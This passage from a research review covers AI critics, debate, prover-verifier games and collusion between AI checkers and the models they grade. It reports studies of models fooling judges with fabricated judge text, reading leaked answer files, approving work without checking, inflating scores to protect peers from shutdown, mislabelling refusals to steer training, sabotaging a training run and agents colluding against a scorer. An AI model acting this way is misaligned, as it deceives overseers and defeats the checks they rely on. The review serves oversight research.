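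Training two different models on the same data can also make them more alike. Chen, Wang and colleagues found that it reduced self-preference in both models. If it did so by giving them the same preferences, they would be less useful as independent checks on each other.

### Why the training checker should not be the released reviewer

OpenAI's Trębacz and colleagues argue that developers should not use the same checker to train a coding model and to review its code after release. The two checkers need a different balance between missed faults and false alarms, and they have different information. A training checker can have extra details about the task, while a released reviewer often has to work from incomplete instructions and guess what the developer intended.

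They also worry that a writer trained too heavily to satisfy a checker may learn to write overly cautious or stylised code, which would frustrate users and make review less effective. If the same checker then reviewed that code, it would be judging work that training had already shaped to its preferences.

OpenAI therefore trains its reviewer as a separate task. But the reviewer and the code writer are still the same underlying model, so the reviewer may share weaknesses with the checker used in training. In Rentschler and Roberts's maths experiment, the model learned phrases that fooled judges from several model families, so giving the reviewer a different job may not be enough to keep it from being fooled.

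### What can anchor the loop?

Tests and fixed rules work well where they apply. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, used a program to check every rubric item that a program could decide and an AI judge for the rest. Their trained model scored 4.7 points higher than the original across 15 benchmarks and also did better than one trained only on tasks with checkable answers. *AudioRSI* (2026) similarly keeps a reward for the correct answer and adds the model's own comparison of its reasoning:

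total reward = reward for the answer + α × reward from self-criticism

The number α sets how much the model's opinion counts. Self-criticism can then distinguish between two lines of reasoning that reach the same answer.

Training can also use tests to reward a critic for good advice. In *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026), a critic of web pages earns a reward for diagnosing faults that browser tests confirm and for advice that improves the page when the writer follows it. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) takes a similar approach to work that no program can test, but relies on another AI judge to decide whether the advice helped.

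A test is a weak check if the model doing the work can read the answers. Some of Wahi's agents found old result files that contained the expected answers and scored 100% on a set of contract tasks. Without access to the files, the same agent scored 68.1%. The perfect score revealed the cheating because honest analysis could not have produced the expected answer to one of the tasks. Wahi now recommends deliberately including such impossible tasks and investigating any perfect score.

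Formal proofs are harder to fake, because a program can check every step, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question. For proofs in ordinary language, as in DeepSeek's system, the checking ultimately relies on the mathematicians' scores.

Even a few human labels can be effective, as the 1% result in the maths experiment suggests, but a bad label can do a lot of damage. In one of Wahi's systems, a software error caused a contract without the required tax clauses to be labelled acceptable. The agent lost marks for correctly reporting the missing clauses, so the model that rewrote the agent's instructions deleted the tax rules.

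A frozen judge doesn't change along with the writer, but the writer can still learn its weaknesses. Rentschler and Roberts found little difference between a frozen judge and one that kept learning, and accuracy eventually fell under two frozen judges from other model families. In *RLVP* (2026), a model's own critic caught every violation of a rule but raised false alarms about 6% of the time. Training on the critic's verdicts achieved nothing, whether or not the critic was frozen, while training on a fixed rule worked in every run.

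An unrelated judge is most useful if the writer never receives its scores or advice. In *AppliedScientist*, the agent had no chance to adapt to the outside reviewer, so comparing the two reviewers' scores could show that the advising reviewer's had risen faster. If a developer chooses revisions or training runs by the outside judge's scores, the work can adapt to that judge too.

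## Can copies of one model be made to criticise each other?

Developers can train copies of one model to criticise each other, and the criticism often helps a weaker judge reject bad work. The criticism works best when the judge checks each objection instead of accepting it on trust. It can't reveal an error that both copies share.

### Teaching a model to state the flaws it notices

A model may recognise that an answer is poor without explaining what is wrong with it. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to measure this gap. The researchers trained OpenAI models to summarise texts, to estimate whether a summary was flawed and to write a critique naming a flaw. Each model then wrote two summaries of the same text. The researchers picked the better one using either the model's own estimates or people's judgments of how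 serious the flaws named in its critiques were.

unstated-flaw gap = quality of summaries picked by estimate − quality of summaries picked by critique

A positive gap means the estimates contained information that the critiques left out. The gap was positive for summaries and a logic puzzle, but negative for addition and reading-comprehension questions. On summaries, it was about the same for large and small models. Some of the gap may not reflect hidden knowledge of flaws, because a model could have guessed a summary's quality from its style. People who saw the critiques still found about 50% more flaws.

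The first large test on code was OpenAI's CriticGPT, which McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, described each bug and checked that an AI critic sometimes missed it. They then ranked critiques of the altered code, and CriticGPT learned from the rankings. It started from the same weights as the ChatGPT models in the study, so it differed from them mainly in its training as a critic.

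CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than contractors who typically had five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. On errors that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred models' critiques to people's in 63% of cases. But people had already caught all of these errors, so the test left out errors that people tend to miss. CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints more often than people did. Contractors who edited its critiques did both less often than CriticGPT alone.

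McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, contractors who read the critique substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second contractor gave such low ratings 6% of the time. The two sets of answers may not be comparable, since the 24% figure includes only answers that CriticGPT had criticised.

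Since 2025, researchers have studied what to reward a critic for. *Critique-RL* (2025) found that rewarding a critic only when the writer's answer improved did not teach it to tell good answers from bad ones, and could make it so cautious that it encouraged the writer to change nothing. *RefCritic* (2025) rewarded both correct verdicts and useful advice, and its critics improved other models' results on hard maths problems. *ReCrit* (2026) trained models to respond better to criticism. It raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on science questions after criticism from 38.2% to 51.5%, compared with 41.7% for the best rival training method.

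Stating a flaw convincingly is still harder than noticing it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on maths solutions with known answers. The model learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing a weaker judge of the correct verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge responded too little or too inconsistently to arguments for the model to learn from it.

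### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a way to train models on questions that are too hard for a person to judge directly:

1. Two copies of a model see a question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements that defend their own answer or attack the other's.
3. A judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and picks a winner.
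4. The training process rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

In the original proposal, both copies are allowed to give the same answer. Many later experiments assign them opposite answers, so one copy has to defend a false answer.

To see how this could help, suppose two copies are asked how many primes there are below 1,048,576, and the judge can add but can test only one number for primality. The first copy gives a false total. The second asks it for separate totals for the lower and upper halves of the range. At least one of these must also be false, so the second copy challenges that total and asks the first to split that half again. After 20 rounds, the copies disagree about a single number, which the judge can test.

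Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect play, this kind of debate can settle any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the solution takes. Real debates also depend on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which the researchers say only experiments can test.

### Why would identical copies expose each other?

Opposed rewards can make exposing a flaw worthwhile even when the two copies have the same weights, much as *Advocates* proposed for people. In the training runs by Kenton and colleagues, the writer earns r, the share of the judge's votes in favour of its answer, and the critic earns 1 − r. In a made-up example, the writer gives a faulty answer, and the judge accepts it 80% of the time if the critic doesn't object but only 30% of the time if the critic points out the flaw:

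| Critic's choice | Writer earns | Critic earns with opposed rewards | Critic earns if acceptance pays both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't object | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Point out the flaw | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

With opposed rewards, pointing out the flaw raises the critic's reward by 0.5. If both copies are rewarded for acceptance, pointing it out lowers the critic's reward by 0.5. If the developer instead pooled the opposed rewards and split them equally, each copy would receive 0.5 whatever the critic did, so the critic would have no incentive to point out the flaw. Irving and colleagues also warn against rewarding both debaters for appearing honest, because the debaters could then collude on lies that are consistent with each other.

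The writer and the critic share one set of weights, so the model's total reward across the two roles is always 1. Training can still improve the critic by comparing critiques with each other. Kenton and colleagues held an answer fixed and had the model write several critiques of it. A critique that lowers the judge's approval more than the others do gets a higher reward, so training can reinforce it even though it reduces the writer's reward.

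The table assumes that the critic can see the flaw. Opposed rewards don't help when both copies share the error. The critic also gains by lowering the judge's approval whether or not its objection is true. If an invented objection lowers the judge's approval of a correct answer from 90% to 60%, the critic's reward rises from 0.1 to 0.4. The writer then has to refute the objection in terms the judge can follow.

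### What did early experiments find?

Irving and colleagues first tried debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. It identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9% of the time when an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing them. However, the lying debater could only show real pixels, while a debater using words can make up evidence.

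*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debates about stories that the debaters could read but the judges could not. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. Some of this benefit came from the debaters quoting evidence that the judges lacked.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, added maths, coding and logic tasks and compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and a judge questions it. The opening example, where a user asks a coding agent whether its own change is safe, is close to consultancy. Debate gave better results than consultancy on every task when the consultant had to defend a randomly assigned answer, but that comparison favours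 debate because the consultant often had to argue for something false. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

### Is one critique enough?

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, made a fairer comparison by letting models argue for what they believed. A model solved a programming problem or visual puzzle, a copy of it agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy version, the writer defended its solution without a critic. The researchers scored judges by averaging their F1 on correct and incorrect solutions:

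| Writer and critic | Judge | Gain from debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 7.3 to 14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points (not significant) |

In the three successful pairings, the judge's false approval rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, and the judge rejected correct solutions about as often as before. The critic in these pairings was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the gpt-oss pairing, the critic was no better than the judge. Without a critic, the judge had also worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers examined, but with a critic it had done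 so in only 16% to 31%. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

The first critique produced nearly all the gain, and further rounds made no measurable difference, so a developer who only needs a verdict could ask a copy for one critique and skip the rest of the debate. Extra computation does not explain the gain on the programming problems, because adding a second consultant did not close the gap with debate.

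### Training copies against each other

Further rounds may matter more when the debaters are learning. Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on maths problems, with a smaller, frozen Gemini model as the judge and no answer key for the judge to consult. In one version the model only wrote solutions, and in the other it also criticised them.

Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text falsely presented as coming from the judge or a critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. These tricks did not appear when the model was trained with a critic, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

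The best accuracy was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one and 77.3% when the reward came from the real answers. The critic therefore closed a little under half of the gap:

(74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6) = 45%

The gain of about two points is small, but the stability is valuable because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy starts to fall and training should stop.

Even when its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, the critic learned from its reward to object to them, often over the wording of the problem. In early trials it won almost every debate by writing at great length, so the researchers limited its critiques to 150 words or fewer. When they weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations and falsely claimed that the writer had misread the question. Letting the writer reply brought accuracy almost back to its level with the stronger judge.

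Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will learn to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. They cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the writer became more accurate but the critic exploited the judge with false objections. In Kenton and colleagues' own preliminary trials, a critic that did not learn alongside the writer was no better than no critic. All of these results come from maths, where a false objection is easier to expose than in an essay or a research plan.

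### Training the judge as well

Prover–verifier games also train the judge, which requires problems with known answers. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a "helpful" model to write correct solutions that a small verifier would accept and a "sneaky" one to write wrong solutions that would fool it. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones and became harder to fool.

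As training progressed, people working under time pressure also became better at checking the helpful model's solutions and worse at checking the sneaky model's. The method can therefore make honest work easier to check, but it also trains a model to hide mistakes from people.

Training a model to write solutions that are easy to check can also make it worse at solving problems. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids this by leaving the solver unchanged and training a separate model to turn its answer into a checkable proof. A "sneaky" rival is given the correct answer and tries to write a convincing proof of a wrong one. The paper proves that, with ideal players, the separate model would present the solver's answer faithfully and the verifier could tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

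### Does it matter who judges?

Sharing weights between the debaters helps by keeping them evenly matched. Irving and colleagues worry that a much stronger debater could tell lies that its opponent can't refute. But if the judge had those weights too, it would have the same blind spots as the debaters. Both Kenton and colleagues and Elasky and colleagues used judges with different weights from the debaters but from the same developer, so the judges and debaters may still have shared some errors.

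Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people and a range of models as judges of debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The debates were about little-known scientific and technological developments, and the judges chose between two statements before and after reading one:

| Judge | Correct before | Correct after |
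|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were significant. The one Claude judge did worse after the debates, but two unrelated models did too, so choosing a judge from another developer is not enough. People gained the most but had the most room to improve, and their final score was not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Hearing from a single consultant did not help people.

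Carro and colleagues also gave some AI judges a false belief about the topic of each debate, then had panels of judges discuss it. In panels of seven Claude Sonnet 4 copies, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed models from several developers, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. The mixed panels also had varied personas, which may have contributed to the difference.

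Other experiments challenge the claim that lies are harder to defend. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges sided with a debater whose argument exploited a cognitive bias in 121 of 196 cases. Only 13 of 194 written explanations alluded to the bias. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that when listeners had little initial confidence, AI models were equally persuasive arguing for true and false claims. Those conversations had no opposing debater, though, and debate relies on one to expose the falsehood.

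Supporters of debate have tried to give honest debaters a provable advantage. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents a formal version in which the side with the correct answer can always earn more, even with limited computation. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by the same researchers, addresses arguments that are persuasive but too convoluted for the judge to evaluate. These guarantees depend on the judge performing its role correctly, and a dishonest debater could still win by exploiting a judge's predictable biases.

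Some judges may do better when models collaborate than when they debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 worked through their disagreements step by step instead of trying to win. This helped the weakest judge 6.3% more than debate did, but stronger judges did 2.8% to 3.7% better with debate.

### Hiding who said what

Copies can also debate cooperatively by reading each other's answers, revising their own and taking a vote. Their rewards are not opposed, so nothing discourages them from simply agreeing. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested whether copies respond to an argument or to the label showing who made it.

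Each of five copies saw its own previous answer and one from another copy. When the two differed, the researchers recorded how often the model switched answers and how often it kept its own. Copies of one model are equally likely to be right on average, so without any bias the two rates should be about the same. On medical questions, a 32-billion-weight Qwen model switched 80.0% of the time and kept its own answer 19.2% of the time. After the researchers removed the labels showing which answer was its own, the rates were 51.2% and 48.8%.

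The labels made models favour the other copy's answer in 18 of 20 combinations of model and question set, and their own in the other two. This is the opposite of the leniency models show when rating their own patches, but it fits their tendency to give way when challenged.

Removing the labels reduced harmful changes more than useful ones. For the Qwen model on medical questions, switches from a right answer to a wrong one fell by 64.3%, and switches from a wrong answer to a right one fell by 14.9%. Removing the labels did not always remove the imbalance, and a small Llama model went from favouring the other copy's answer by 15.1 points to favouring its own by 15.7. In a debate with opposed rewards, the debaters have to know which side they are on, so removing the labels could help only the judge.

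## Do AI checkers collude with the systems they check?

In experiments, AI checkers have knowingly approved work that their instructions told them to reject. Most had either learned to do so from their rewards or were protecting conduct they considered right. Few had made any kind of deal with the system that produced the work.

### What would count as collusion?

Suppose one copy of a model writes a patch with a security hole, and another copy, acting as the checker, approves it. The approval is collusion if it serves a shared aim or is part of an exchange between the two copies. But the checker may instead have missed the hole, favoured a familiar style or accepted the first copy's claim that the patch was safe.

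Many AI judges are lenient toward every system they check. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges on runs by agents that operate computers, and the judges wrongly accepted runs three times as often as they wrongly rejected them. They relied more on the agent's account than on the screenshots, so they tended to miss failures when the agent claimed success. A study of collusion first has to subtract this ordinary leniency.

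Four kinds of evidence help to tell collusion from its alternatives:

- Knowledge of the flaw: if the checker's reasoning identifies the hole before it approves the patch, a shared error can't explain the approval.
- Rewards: collusion for gain should weaken when the gain stops, while a taste for a familiar style should remain.
- The partner: a checker that believes any confident claim will also believe a stranger's, but one that is protecting a particular partner should be stricter with a stranger.
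- Auditing: a colluding checker has a reason to behave better when someone is watching, or to lie about what it saw. A checker that missed the hole has nothing to hide.

None of these is conclusive alone. Self-preference also depends on who wrote the work, and an honest checker may take more care during an audit. If the researchers told the model to collude, its obedience is weak evidence of what it would do without that instruction.

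### Agents that learned to skip the check

The most detailed evidence of uninstructed behavior comes from the log game. In this game, two agents must not approve each other's work without seeing a full log, but the log is too long to send. According to *PROVE*, when Shi and colleagues first ran the game with ten models, both agents approved without the log at least once in 93.6% of runs.

The reward explains why. An agent earns 10 points when its verdict matches whether its partner's work was correct, even if it broke the rule to reach that verdict. In *PROVE*'s tests, the work was correct about 87% of the time, so the average rewards without the log were:

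approve: 0.87 × 10 = 8.7 points

reject: 0.13 × 10 = 1.3 points

The untrained agents approved the work without the log in 72.5% of their verdicts. Most of the work they approved was sound, but they also approved about 81% of the bad work.

In *Sticky Collusion*, Joshua Cahyono had pairs of agents look for bugs in Python functions and then judge each other's work. Once both agents had approved without the log in two episodes, Cahyono saved their history and resumed it several times, changing one thing each time. With 15 saved histories for each of three models, these were the shares of later episodes in which both agents approved:

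| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty for approving without the log | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty, with an audit message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, both memories erased | 0% | 0% | 0% |
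| Separate pairs that never had a reward | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The reward started the habit, and the agents' memory of earlier episodes kept it going. One Gemini agent had information that the reward had stopped but still approved, noting that "strict adherence led to failure" in the past. The habit may be less persistent in other pairs, because Cahyono used only pairs that had formed it within ten episodes. In a small trial with database searches, telling GPT-6-Luna that the reward had stopped cut approvals to 1 episode in 25.

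Cahyono also replaced one agent in each pair with a newcomer that had no memory of the game. When the reward was no longer given, the remaining agent still approved without the log in 73%, 99% and 56% of its verdicts for the three models, while the newcomer never did. Telling GPT-6-Luna that its partner was new made no difference.

With the reward still in place, joint approval resumed within five episodes in 43 of 60 runs (72%) when the newcomer was a copy of the same model, and in 69 of 90 (77%) when it was a different model. Sharing weights therefore did not clearly make joint approval more likely to resume. For GPT-6-Luna and Gemini, it resumed more often with one experienced agent than with two new ones. With DeepSeek, it resumed in every run in both cases.

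### A deal or a habit?

The agents in this game knew they were breaking a rule, but they usually had no reason to think the work was bad. Cahyono used ten GPT-6-Luna histories to test how far the agents would go to help a partner. An auditor asked each agent whether the log had arrived, and the partner lost 10 points if the agent honestly said "no". The agents answered honestly all 60 times. When a partner admitted that its work might be wrong and asked for approval as a favour, the agents approved wrong work in only 2 of 27 cases.

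Agents of all three models also almost entirely stopped approving bad work once they could read the logs. When Cahyono lifted the limit on messages and planted faults in one agent's work, the partners approved only 2 of 135 faulty pieces. The agents seem to have learned to accept a summary when they can't see a log, which is closer to a bad habit than to loyalty. Unlike the supervisor in Tirole's model, they needed no bribe, because each agent already received reward for approving.

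Nine of the 45 saved pairs came closer to collusion by making an explicit agreement. In one, a Gemini agent proposed, "let's agree to accept if our conclusions seem reasonable". These pairs kept approving in every episode after the reward stopped, but so did nearly all the other DeepSeek and Gemini pairs, so the agreement may have had little effect.

Training can reduce how often one agent approves without the log while leaving its partner's behavior unchanged. *PROVE* trained a Qwen model with rewards that depended on whether it had the log, and joint approvals fell from 65.0% to 1.0% of episodes. When the trained agent was paired with an untrained one, it approved without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, while the untrained agent still did so in 69.0%.

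### Judges that protect other models

A checker may also be lenient because a bad grade would harm the model it is grading. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 study by Potter and colleagues, tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In one scenario, described in the supplement *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a model grades another AI agent. Company policy is to shut down any agent that scores below 80, and this agent's true score is lower.

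All eight models in the study protected the other agent in at least some scenarios without being told to, by inflating its score or by other means. They did this more for agents that had cooperated with them before. Fortune (2026) reported that some models graded accurately when they thought people were watching but inflated scores when they thought nobody was. This difference is hard to explain as an honest mistake.

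*Peer-Preservation in LLMs* repeated parts of the study with five of the models and confirmed the direction of the effect but not its size. The results for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. The replication also added a control in which a low score would get a human employee fired. The four models tested this way protected the employee about as much as they protected an AI agent.

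Fortune (2026) later quoted the original researchers as suggesting that the models might have a general aversion to harming others, or something like "AI solidarity". The human control fits the general aversion better. An inflated grade is equally misleading under either explanation, but a developer who expects solidarity among AIs might wrongly assume that a model will grade people strictly.

There is stronger evidence that a judge can deliberately give an answer it knows is wrong. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) gave judges 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused, on ethical grounds, an instruction such as helping with political surveillance. The judge had to label whether Sonnet had followed its instructions, and the correct label was always "non-compliant". The researchers varied what they said the labels were for.

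Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of cases when the correct label would be used to train future models not to refuse. Its error rate was 27.8% with no stated consequence and 16.7% when the wrong label would discourage refusals instead. Reversing the consequence in this way lowered Claude Opus 4.8's error rate from 74.4% to 3.3%. In some cases, the judge acknowledged the refusal in its written reasoning, then gave the training consequence as its reason for calling the response compliant.

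The judges could have declined to answer. When given an explicit option to do so, most Claude judges used it in most cases, but Sonnet 4.6 still gave the wrong label 26.7% of the time. A stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's error rate to 6.7%, mainly because the model then usually refused to give a label.

This fits the definition of collusion better than the log game does, because the judge and writer appear to share the aim of preserving refusals they consider right. But they had no contact, and the writer was always a Claude model, so a fairer test of loyalty would include the same refusals by another company's model. Judges from four other developers gave the wrong label in only 1.1% to 14.4% of cases, but the researchers had chosen topics that Claude models tend to treat as moral issues.

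Telling an AI judge the consequences of its scores can also make it more lenient, even when protecting another model is an unlikely motive. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three older judges rate a fixed set of answers as safe or unsafe. One DeepSeek judge flagged 33.1% of the subtly harmful answers when told of no consequence, 30.8% when told that low scores would get the model being judged shut down, and 23.3% when told that high scores would get it released to millions of users.

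A judge protecting the other model should have reacted most to the threat of shutdown. Gupta and colleagues suspect that training taught the judges to avoid conflict. A keyword search of the DeepSeek judge's reasoning in 4,560 judgments found no mention of the consequences, so reading a judge's reasoning may not reveal what influenced it.

### Can a monitor detect collusion?

Some researchers report detecting collusion almost perfectly with probes that read a model's activations. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) found that much of this success came from how the tests were built.

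In the main experiment, three to eight copies of a Qwen model discuss a case for four rounds and then vote between two options. Some of the copies receive a secret instruction to steer the group toward the option the evidence doesn't support, so all the collusion in this experiment is induced.

Testing the monitor after the vote can overstate its usefulness. A rule that flagged any group in which someone had voted for the colluders' option reached an AUROC of 0.990, but it detected nothing before the vote, when a warning would be most useful.

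A probe meant to detect collusion may detect the instruction to collude rather than the decision to obey it. In earlier tests, every colluder had received such an instruction and no honest agent had. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the instruction and refused. One published probe did no better than chance at distinguishing these refusers from colluders, with an AUROC of 0.46. A reconstruction of another detector flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

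Mohsin and Rahman then trained their own probe, with refusers among the honest examples. It separated the two sets of examples perfectly, but its AUROC fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction and the private messages from the text it processed. In a second task, where the group had to approve or reject a flawed code change, the same removal lowered the AUROC from 1.00 to 0.75.

Most of the probe's advantage over monitors that read the conversation came from its access to traces of an instruction that those monitors couldn't see. The conversation itself may contain no evidence of collusion. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the chosen option before the vote. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from this advantage that probes are better monitors.

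Activations seem to contain some information about the decision itself. When every special agent received the same instruction and could choose whether to follow it, a probe trained on those choices still had an AUROC of 0.73 after the instruction was gone. At a threshold that raised false alarms on 1% of honest groups, it detected 45% of attempts to collude.

These results may not carry over to collusion that nobody requested. On recorded episodes of the log game, Mohsin and Rahman's probe did no better than chance, while a classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC of 0.89 because the agents had discussed their rule-breaking openly.

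### Would more capable copies collude?

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) argues that developers should expect collusion by default from AI agents that set prices. In its experiments, DeepSeek-R1 agents running rival firms tended to keep prices above the competitive level, even when instructed not to collude. The paper argues that these results are not just an artifact of simplified games, because real markets have stable competitors and repeated dealings, which should make coordination easier. The argument applies less directly to checking, since rival sellers always gain from higher prices, while a checker gains from approving only if its rewards or aims favour approval.

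*PROVE* gives a reason to expect more unverified approval as models improve, even without a hidden aim. Suppose a checker without the log earns 1 for a correct verdict and loses 1 for a wrong one, and a developer adds an extra penalty for approving bad work. If p is the share of work that is correct, rejecting pays better only when:

extra penalty > (4p − 2) ÷ (1 − p)

As the writer improves, a checker gains more by approving work without looking at it, so the penalty must rise. It must exceed about 11 when 87% of the work is correct, and 36 when 95% is.

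More capable models did not reliably collude more in the experiments. In the log game, pairs of Gemini 3.7 Flash models jointly approved in 85% of episodes and pairs of Gemma 4 31B models in 14%, although the two models solved similar shares of their own tasks. In the peer-preservation replication, the smaller models in one Qwen family generally protected other agents more than the larger ones.

The experiments also make the conflict unusually obvious. The log game has a rule that agents can satisfy only by rejecting everything, and the judges in the other studies are told exactly what a low score or a label will do. Lynch and colleagues warn that their results do not measure how often such conduct occurs in real use, because the researchers searched for scenarios that would produce it.

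Lynch and colleagues are still concerned that two failures they observed in simulations could occur together. In a separate simulation, a Gemini agent secretly sabotaged a training run it objected to. If the judge reviewing that run shared the objection, it might not report the sabotage, and the people relying on the judge would not know. The researchers have not seen both failures in the same system.

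Outside such simulations, agents have coordinated against a check. *PROVE* recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI agents under test, which were meant to be isolated from one another, worked together against an evaluation's scorer to make it pass tasks that could not be solved.

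## How can the conflict be tested for and limited?

A developer can measure the conflict by giving the checker faulty work, some of it its own and some from another model, and comparing how much it approves in the same session and in a fresh one. The best-measured remedies are fresh sessions and tests whose expected answers come from outside the model. The case for human approval still rests mostly on an analogy with accounting.

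### A two-by-two test

The test follows the design of Khullar and colleagues, who separately varied who had written a piece of work and where the checker saw it. The developer collects work with known faults and asks the same question about each piece in both places. To show another model's work in the same session, the developer inserts it into the conversation as though the checker had written it. These are invented false approval rates:

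| | Same session | Fresh session | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker's own work | 30% | 18% | 12 points |
| Another model's work | 16% | 15% | 1 point |

The same session costs 12 points on the checker's own work and 1 point on another model's, so 11 points belong to the combination:

(30 − 18) − (16 − 15) = 11

A test on stored work by other models would show only the 1-point difference. A fresh session would cut the checker's approval of its own faulty work from 30% to 18%, close to its rate for another model's. Lowering the rate much further would take a better checker or better evidence.

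Each cell also needs to include correct work. If the checker approves both correct and faulty work more often in the same session, it has become more permissive in general, and a stricter threshold might help. If it approves only the faulty work more often, it has become worse at telling the two apart.

Small choices in how a test is set up can obscure the effect it is meant to measure. In an early trial by Guey and Bougault, models saw several similar edits to one draft and accepted only about 44% of the good ones, often objecting that another edit already covered the problem. With one edit per draft, they accepted 84% of the good ones. The early trial also told a model that it had written a draft, which is a poor substitute for having it write one.

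### How many faults does the test need?

With n faulty pieces in each cell, the 95% margin of error on the 11 points is roughly:

1.96 × √(0.62 ÷ n)

The 0.62 is the sum of p(1 − p) over the four approval rates. With 100 pieces per cell, the margin of error is 15 points, so the true figure could be from −4 to 26. About 400 per cell would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size. If one in five of the model's changes is faulty, the model has to attempt about 2,000 tasks to produce 400 faulty changes. A developer who only wants to know whether a fresh session helps needs about 200 faulty pieces of the model's own work.

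These figures apply when every judgment is independent. Showing the same pieces in both places usually reduces the number needed, because differences between pieces cancel out. Three judgments of the same piece don't count as three independent judgments, so Guey and Bougault averaged repeated decisions before comparing drafts.

The two sets of faults must also be equally hard to find. Suppose the other model's faulty programs mostly crash as soon as they start. The checker will reject them wherever it sees them, and the 1-point difference will reveal nothing about authorship. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, used a simple measure of difficulty that a developer could borrow for matching:

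difficulty = 1 − (tests the program fails ÷ all tests)

A program that fails 3 of 60 tests scores 0.95, and one that fails 30 scores 0.5. The score measures how rarely a fault shows up when the program runs, which may differ from how hard the fault is to spot by reading the code. A developer could also match faults by how often an unrelated third model catches them.

### Replaying past incidents

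Faults that caused past incidents make a more realistic test. OpenAI's *Datadog uses Codex for system-level code review* (2026) describes how Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, rebuilt pull requests that had contributed to such incidents and had Codex review them. The engineers responsible for those incidents judged that Codex's comments would have made a difference in more than 10 cases, about 22% of the total.

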